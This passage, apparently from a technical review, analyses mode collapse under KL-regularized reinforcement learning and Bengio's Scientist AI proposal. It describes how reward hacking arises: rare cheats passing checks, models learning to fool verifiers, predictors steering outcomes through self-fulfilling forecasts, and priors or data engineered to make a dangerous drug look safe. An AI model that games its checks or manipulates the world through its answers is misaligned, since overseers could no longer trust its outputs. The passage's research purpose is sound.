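*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to the target distribution that the objective defines. A low β magnifies the effect of small reward differences on that distribution, and at any β, equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. The paper concludes that the usual settings tend to specify a target with a single peak, so a model that collapses has optimized the objective correctly.

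For right-or-wrong rewards, this target is the one Dymetman treats as ideal. He wants to preserve the reference policy's diversity, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be about equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' account is persuasive for graded rewards, but it can't explain a fall in pass@k on training problems with right-or-wrong rewards, because the target doesn't make any correct answer less likely.

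Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers a bonus. A common good answer serves as the anchor, and an equally good answer y receives a bonus of β · log(π0(anchor)/π0(y)), which makes the two equally likely under the target distribution. At β = 0.001, an answer 100 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of about 0.005. On a 2026 project page, GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increases diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

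The bonus also removes a protection against rare cheats. In the earlier example, where a rare cheat passes the same check as honest work, the ordinary target at low temperature still puts 99.5 percent of its probability on honest work. If there were one honest solution and one cheat, MARA's target would put half its probability on the cheat.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way training increases reward. For a single choice, ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward changes the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

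d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Because p multiplies a, a common correct answer gets a bigger push than an equally good rare one. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60 and 20 percent and the remaining 20 percent of answers are wrong. By the time the wrong answers have fallen to 0.1 percent, the odds between the correct ones have grown from 3 to 1 to nearly 30 to 1.

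*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the same winner-take-all behavior for GRPO. Among the correct ways of reasoning about a problem, the one that starts out most probable eventually displaces the others.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they say that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm. In the natural gradient ascent that Müller and Cayci study, the factor p drops out, so the relative odds of equally rewarded answers never change. The theorem also doesn't carry over to training with a KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues say it does. The penalty subtracts β · log(p/π0) from each reward, and the reward-tilted target is then the only policy that gives every answer nonzero probability and that training leaves unchanged. Later in the same paper, they more accurately describe the penalty as opposing collapse.

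However, the penalty may act too slowly to matter, because the factor p also weakens recovery. For example, an answer might fall from 10 percent probability under the reference policy to 0.01 percent while an equally rewarded answer takes the rest. At β = 0.01, with Dymetman's step size and number of steps, the penalty would then raise the first answer's log odds by only about 0.01. This may be why his model stayed collapsed even though it could represent the target and had exact gradients.

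One of Sinha and colleagues' experiments supports their diagnosis. An agent moves through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. If it took every route equally often, it would reach the first destination 83 percent of the time. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, the agent found both destinations early but ended up going to the first nearly 100 percent of the time.

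### Sampling in proportion to reward

Sinha and colleagues correct for this with inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's share of the current group of samples. This cancels the factor p, so the policy converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) also aims to match a reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. Its final target is proportional to π0(y) · exp(15 · r(y)), the ordinary reward-tilted distribution, which is already the optimum of KL-penalized reward maximization. The factor of 15 corresponds to a temperature of 1/15, or about 0.067. FlowRL measures rewards in standard deviations within each group of eight answers, so this temperature is on a different scale from a β applied to raw scores.

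FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the answer, to keep long answers from destabilizing training. This changes the target considerably. With r̂ for the standardized reward and |y| for the number of tokens, the loss is zero only if

log( π(y)/π0(y) ) = |y| · ( 15 · r̂(y) − log Z )

For answers of 1,000 tokens, the temperature is effectively 1/15,000. The log odds between a right and a wrong answer two standard deviations apart in reward would have to shift by 30,000 nats, which a training run of ordinary length is unlikely to achieve. We therefore can't infer much from the number 15 about how closely the trained model follows its reward.

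FlowRL had higher average accuracy on six mathematics tests than GRPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages were 48.4 percent for FlowRL, 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they were 35.6, 32.0 and 32.5, although GRPO scored 10 points higher than FlowRL on one test. GPT-4o-mini gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity rating it gave PPO's.

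Sinha and colleagues got a less favorable result when they measured what share of the distinct valid answers a trained model could produce. They used HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have many valid answers. All three methods included a KL penalty toward the original model.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 27% | 90% |
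| Boolean programs | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These differences are large and are averaged over five runs. The size of the gain depends on the settings. The causal-graph figure ranged from 18 to 44 percent across the group sizes and clipping thresholds tested. In a molecule-design task with a budget of 5,000 evaluations, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 distinct molecules above the required score, while the standard method found one.

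Proportional sampling suits tasks like these, where the reward is trustworthy. With a flawed reward it can do worse than a KL penalty, because a target proportional to reward alone ignores the reference policy. In the earlier three-answer example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 5, this target would raise the exploit's probability from 0.01 percent to 62.5 percent and lower true utility from 1.10 to 0.63.

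### From lost strategies to lost accuracy

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies a later stage, in which accuracy itself collapses. Huang, Xu and Li trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes: GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO with either a KL penalty or a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which uses a symmetric measure of divergence. Accuracy on competition mathematics improved for a while under all five recipes, then dropped abruptly.

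They define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates tend to raise or lower together. On mathematics problems, these groups mostly matched recognizably different solution methods. In their theory, training concentrates on one strategy per problem, but solving a varied set of problems requires a minimum number of strategies, so accuracy fails when concentration leaves too few. They expect multiple-choice tests to be an exception because very different questions share the same few answers. On one such test with four options, concentration did not always cause accuracy to collapse.

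Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. This is the zero-temperature limit again, applied to strategies instead of single answers. The proof doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards or establish whether a larger β would have prevented concentration in their KL-penalized runs.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model four different solution methods for each training problem, written in advance by another language model, and adds a penalty when some strategies grow faster than others. On AIME26, a 30-problem competition, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 56.7 percent with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3 percent with GRPO, with or without a KL penalty. At four attempts per problem, the difference was 16 correct answers out of 120. At 128 attempts per problem,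 the advantage was 32.6 percentage points. Supplying the four methods without the balancing penalty helped little or not at all.

The balancing penalty is smallest when the probability of each strategy's correct answers has grown by the same factor relative to the reference policy, as it does in the exact posterior for right-or-wrong rewards. Pushing the model toward that posterior made it more accurate here, but in the OpenAI experiments with a flawed reward model, a closer match to the posterior brought no measurable benefit.

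### Checks that make mistakes

An automatic check can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. Rad and colleagues analyze what GRPO does with such a check, using a single number:

J = P(pass | right) − P(pass | wrong)

Without a KL penalty, the model's share of wrong answers goes to zero if J is positive and to one if J is negative. If J is zero, the share doesn't move systematically. When J is positive, noise delays learning but doesn't change the final share of wrong answers.

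They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with β = 0, deliberately flipping some of the check's results. The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt. Each figure below is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Passes among right answers | Passes among wrong answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
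| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is clear. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean checks eventually lead to the same accuracy.

With any positive β, their equations have one stable resting point between all right and all wrong. They did not test this, because they trained only without a penalty. For a misleading check, the resting point may be very close to all wrong. For example, under their equation, a model that starts out right half the time and trains on the check in the last row settles at 30 percent right for β = 0.1 and about 1 percent for β = 0.001. These figures assume a learning rate of 1, one way of being right and one way of being wrong.

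At low temperatures, the exact posterior gives fewer correct answers than Rad and colleagues' equation does. The posterior multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(0.1/β), which leaves 27 percent of answers correct at β = 0.1 and almost none at β = 0.001. The two differ because, in the equation, the effect of the reward shrinks faster than the effect of the penalty as the share of wrong answers approaches 100 percent.

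A positive J does not guarantee that the target favors right answers, because the analysis assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that each right answer passes 90 percent of the time, one wrong answer in 100 always passes, and the other 99 never do. J is then 0.89. If the model starts out right half the time, the wrong answers that always pass still become more likely than the right ones in the exact target once β falls below 0.022. Training can exploit consistent mistakes like these, and an average error rate does not reveal them.

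### KL coefficients in practice and what else limits drift

Published recipes for training reasoning models often use a small KL coefficient or none. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, one of which introduced the open-source training system DAPO, that argue for dropping the penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Rad and colleagues used β = 0, and GX-Chen and colleagues' project page gives 0.001 as an example of a low setting. Ono and colleagues and *ARMOR* tested coefficients ranging from 0 to 1. These are research settings and open recipes, so they don't establish what the largest developers use for their released models.

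With a reliable right-or-wrong check, changing the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 hardly changes the optimal policy unless the problem is very hard for the reference policy. The coefficient matters much more if some wrong answers pass the check slightly more often than right ones, or if the reward is graded.

Without a KL penalty, clipping is the most common way to restrain changes to the policy. GRPO and its variants compare the current policy with the slightly older one that generated the samples. Once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent, in the direction the reward favors, that answer stops contributing to the update. Clipping therefore limits the change at each step but not the total change over training. If an answer starts with a very low probability that rises by 20 percent at each of 100 updates, it ends up about 80 million times as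 likely. Rad and colleagues calculate that when steps are small, clipping has no first-order effect on where training is heading.

Training also slows down when a problem becomes easy. GRPO bases its updates on differences in reward within a group of answers, so a group in which every answer passes has no effect. At 99 percent accuracy, this happens in 85 percent of groups of 16. DAPO explicitly drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. But the slowdown is only as reliable as the check, because a model that has learned to fool the check will also produce groups in which every answer passes.

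A short run can take the place of a KL penalty, at least in idealized training, where Müller and Cayci show that early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent. Developers then need to know when to stop. Huang and colleagues propose a warning index that measures how far the model's different answers push its output probabilities in the same direction. In their runs, the index crossed its alarm threshold before accuracy collapsed. Both the index and the held-out accuracy check that developers already use can warn of a loss of diversity or skill, but neither would reveal a flaw that the held-out test shares with the training check.

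## Argument: whether the results apply to predictors trained on fixed data

The policies discussed so far learn from a score on their outputs. Scientist AI is a proposal for a model that instead learns, from a fixed set of records, how likely statements are to be true. Its target is also a Bayesian posterior, but the results on low temperature and heavy tails don't apply to that ideal target. Similar problems can arise if the trained model only approximates the target, or if someone builds a search around the model.

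### A predictor of statements

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which act in the world to reach goals. LawZero, a research organization that Bengio founded, is now building it. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement with some context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030.

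*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. Before training, a step called contextualization labels every record. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded as someone having written this, and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true.

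The target is the posterior P_n, obtained by conditioning a prior P_0 over theories of how the world works on a dataset D_n of n records. The Predictor's answer to a question should be the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still includes that risk, which a model that relied on a single theory might miss.

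### Two requirements on training

The first requirement is that the training objective J have the posterior as its only minimizer:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

If several answers were equally good, a model could choose among them according to their effects on the world. A unique minimizer rules this out, but Bengio and colleagues write that uniqueness "alone is not enough" to prevent hidden goals in practice.

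They therefore separately require that nothing in training reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. This covers the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the model. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. LawZero illustrates the difference with a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training on a fixed set of past records does not reward this strategy.

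Requiring a unique optimum doesn't rule out training on a forecast's consequences, because the reward-tilted target is also a unique optimum whenever it exists. Suppose a news service gives a forecasting model one point of reward whenever a reader comes back. The reference policy writes alarming forecasts 10 percent of the time, and only those bring readers back. At β = 0.25, the model at the unique optimum writes alarming forecasts 86 percent of the time, and at β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. The requirement about consequences does rule out this training, since readers return only after the service publishes the forecast.

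That requirement is not sufficient either. A predictor that answers 50 percent to every question satisfies it. A policy trained against a frozen arithmetic checker might also satisfy it. Such a checker does not measure the effects of an answer, but it can still accept wrong answers. Avoiding a flawed score also depends on which posterior is specified in the first requirement.

Bengio and colleagues also state the idea as a symmetry. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer to a question stays the same under every rearrangement of the question's possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. They prove that P_n has this property.

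In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and each published forecast influences the next step. The prior is symmetric between left and right. A predictor that steered the point toward +5 from both sides would violate this symmetry, which requires an equal pull toward −5. The symmetry still allows steering toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The amount of protection against steering therefore depends on which symmetries the prior has.

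A partly trained network makes uneven errors that will almost certainly break the symmetry, so the formal requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is hard to certify from a model's behavior. They have not fully worked out how it relates to the informal rule against rewarding consequences.

### Two posteriors compared

| | Reward-tilted target | Scientist AI's posterior |
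|---|---|---|
| What receives probability | Outputs x | Theories W about the world |
| Prior | Reference policy π0(x) | P_0(W), which favors short theories |
| Likelihood | exp(r(x)/β), from a score | Probability of the records D_n under W |
| Upper limit of the likelihood | None, unless the reward has one | 1 |
| Exponent | 1/β, set by the developer | 1, set by Bayes' rule |
| What the ideal model returns | An output drawn from the target | A probability averaged over theories |

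Each record is a yes-or-no statement, so the probability of the whole dataset under any theory is at most 1. If we treat the log of that probability as a reward, it never exceeds zero and can't have a heavy upper tail, which rules out the heavy-tail problem. The normalizing constant is the prior probability of the data, which is also at most 1, so the posterior exists whenever that prior probability is above zero.

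This depends on how the data are written down. For continuous measurements, the likelihood is a probability density, which can exceed 1. If a theory predicts a measurement exactly, with a stated normal error of standard deviation 0.001, the density at that measurement is about 399. The density grows without limit as the stated error approaches zero.

A limit of 1 does not keep a posterior close to its prior. The density-ratio cap holds for both posteriors, but a sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has a prior probability of about 2^(−1000), so the cap allows a theory to become up to 2^1000 times more probable. Strong evidence should be able to move beliefs that far. The important difference is that an output can gain probability through a mistake in the reward model, while a theory gains it only by making the existing records more probable. The theory may still be wrong if the records are misleading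 or too few.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

In the data-based posterior, an exponent on the likelihood acts as a count of observations. If k independent observations are equally likely under each theory, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by that likelihood k times. Raising one observation's likelihood to the power 1/β therefore has the same effect as seeing it 1/β times. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 counts all the evidence twice without adding any new observations.

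Suppose a drug is either safe, causing a side effect in 10 percent of patients, or dangerous, causing it in 20 percent. The two theories start out equally likely, and 2 of the first 20 patients have the side effect. This result is 2.08 times as likely if the drug is safe.

| β | Patients the formula counts | Probability that the drug is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 19% |
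| 0.25 | 80 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.07% |

A safety rule that blocks any drug with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous would block this one at β = 1 but approve it at β = 0.25. Data from new patients could have corrected the mistake. If the drug is dangerous, another 180 patients would produce about 36 more cases on average, whereas copying the first 20 patients' data nine times always adds 18.

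As β goes to zero, all the probability goes to the theory that fits the data best, as in maximum-likelihood training. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the difference between maximum likelihood and the Bayesian posterior to the difference between maximizing a reward and matching it. Both differences can be written as a change in the exponent.

A reward, such as a reward model's score of 3, usually does not correspond to any number of observations, so no value of β counts the evidence exactly once. The exception is a reward that is the log of a probability, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text, where β = 1 is correct.

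A data-based likelihood has a default exponent of 1, but statisticians sometimes choose a different one. In a tempered posterior, they raise the likelihood to a power below 1 to give the data less weight, often because they suspect that their model is wrong. Powers above 1 make the posterior more concentrated.

Scientist AI's first requirement fixes the exponent at 1 by naming P_n as the minimizer. The ban on consequence signals would not fix it, because a tempered posterior also reweights theories using only past records. The proof that P_n is consequence-invariant therefore applies to the tempered posterior too, even when tempering makes it overconfident.

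Giving extra weight to only part of the evidence can shift the minimum of the loss away from the true probability. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that a classifier trained with double weight on one class has a preference. If the true probability of that class is 10 percent, the weighted loss has its minimum at 18 percent, and that minimum is also unique.

Uneven weights can also enter through the data. If a thousand websites copy one news report, a theory that treats the copies as independent will count the report a thousand times. Contextualization helps because it keeps track of sources and dates, so a better theory can explain the copies by their common origin. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat would mainly teach the model about the people making those claims.

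The 2025 proposal also includes a temperature that developers can adjust. Bengio and colleagues plan to use generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward, to find explanations that make the Predictor's answers more certain. They note that changing the temperature can turn these samplers into approximate optimizers. The low-temperature results apply directly to a sampler used this way, which could settle on an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may produce misleading arguments, because a neutral estimator judges them afterward. The estimator must therefore be reliable even on arguments that a search has selected.

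### When a program searches the predictions

An honest predictor can become part of an agent. A short program could list possible plans, ask the predictor how likely each is to reach a goal, and carry out the plan given the highest probability. The predictor's training would satisfy both requirements, but the whole system would be a maximizer.

One danger is a badly chosen goal. Suppose the program looks for the plan most likely to bring customer complaints to zero. The Predictor may correctly predict that removing the complaint form would work best. The reward error is then in the program's goal, so a better Predictor would not correct it.

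The other danger is error in the Predictor. With the exact posterior, a plan rated at 95 percent has a 95 percent chance of success given the prior and data, however the program found it. A learned Predictor does not guarantee this. Suppose one plan in a million is useless but rated at 99 percent, and no sound plan is rated above 95 percent. A program that picks the highest-rated of 1,000 random plans then has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a useless one. The chance rises to 63 percent with a million plans and to nearly 100 percent with ten million.

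Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become rare among the questions people ask in deployment, provided training converges to the posterior on those questions. They note that rare exceptions can remain. A low error rate over all questions is weak evidence that an answer is correct when a search selected it for being extreme.

They reply that every choice made by the surrounding code, which they call the Scaffold, must follow explicit criteria that people have audited. A guardrail also uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a designated harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that releasing this estimate would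 cause harm, so the system declines to answer.

The guardrail checks one release at a time, so small increases in risk can add up. If each of 50 releases raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 and the effects add, a risk that started at 0.1 percent reaches about 13 percent. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem but assume, without proving it, that the total risk stays acceptable when the guardrail uses the exact posterior. They also leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor outside the paper's scope.

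*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that even a non-agentic system, if asked how to cure cancer, could answer with steps that include building an agent. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter answers a similar worry by saying that people are in a much better position if they can choose whether to turn a predictor into an agent than if their system was an agent from the start. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees.

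The commenter has a point, because people can read and limit an explicit search. A program that draws n plans from a fixed generator and keeps the best is running best-of-n, so the same cap of n applies. Reward maximization inside a network's weights has no visible setting like n. But the cap protects only while operators keep n small, and *AI Safety (2026)* accordingly treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

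Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a system that only answers questions can still manipulate the world through its answers. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is 5 percent, and a 90 percent chance if the forecast is 90 percent, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so even a program with no goal of its own must choose between them. The posterior gives a unique probability of failure for each possible forecast, but it doesn't determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the Scaffold, which may select the safer forecast. They require that training treat a published forecast as an outside intervention and send no signal back through it. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to answer hypothetical questions accurately, such as what would happen if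 a given forecast were published.

### When the trained Predictor differs from the posterior

These guarantees about the ideal target do not establish what a real network will learn. In an exchange under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the model that best predicts the data may well pursue goals, because goal pursuit is a very general method. The other side replies that developers make predictors by fitting past observations, not by giving a confined agent the task of making predictions come true.

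Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound that holds at every step of training:

P(the trained Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a designated harm, computed under P_n, above a set limit. The two factors are defined using bands of Predictors with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band.

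The bound is a theorem, and its proof only averages over the bands. It is an assumption that the right side is small. If there are finitely many bands, some finite C_bad always exists under the paper's other conditions, so whether the bound is small depends on the size of C_bad. For example, if R_shell is 10^(−20) but C_bad is 10^18, the bound is 1 percent.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must wrongly approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They present this number only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. The fraction could be much larger if mistakes are correlated.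 For example, if one Predictor in a hundred had a blind spot for slow manipulation that caused all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be 1 percent.

The case for a small C_bad rests on the ban on consequence signals. Without such a signal, nothing in training directly favors the dangerous Predictors in a band, though training could still favor them by accident. Nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none.

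They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the bound. As the Predictor approaches P_n, the deployed system's risk approaches that of a system guarded by the exact posterior. This result needs no limit on C_bad, but it assumes that training converges and that the ideal guardrail is good enough. We can conclude little from it about a network at the end of an ordinary training run, because such a network may have a low average loss and still be badly wrong on rare questions.

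### When someone engineers the prior or the data

A designer could hide a reward in the prior. Replacing P_0(W) with a prior proportional to P_0(W) · exp(r(W)/β) and conditioning on the data gives an ordinary posterior with an exponent of 1. This posterior can be the unique minimizer of a training objective, and training uses no signal about consequences. The proof of consequence invariance also still holds, because it considers only rearrangements that preserve the designer's prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance is relative to the prior. They assume a neutral prior, such as one that favors short descriptions, and place deliberate engineering of the prior outside their scope.

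In the drug example, a prior that favors "safe" by 10 to 1 lowers the probability of danger after 20 patients from 32 to 5 percent. If the drug is dangerous, data from about 52 more patients would, on average, cancel this bias. For events that have never happened, there may be no data to correct the bias.

Selective data can be harder to correct for. Deleting the two patients who had the side effect lowers the probability of danger to 11 percent, and someone who keeps deleting such patients can make a dangerous drug look safer as the trial grows. The formal model includes variables that represent which records enter the dataset, so a Predictor that accurately modeled the selection could in principle correct for it. Bengio and colleagues believe that data selection would be a difficult way to steer the posterior and would be very unlikely to steer it by accident, but they do not prove this.

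A theory with a hidden agenda might also enter the posterior by accident. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory needs a longer description. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely under the prior, and any loss of accuracy on real data would lower its weight further. At a weight of 1/1,024, it can change an averaged prediction by only about 0.1 percentage points. An optimizer that searches for extreme predictions could still exploit it, much as Cohen and colleagues' reward-seeking policies exploit low-weight hypotheses in a Bayesian reference policy.
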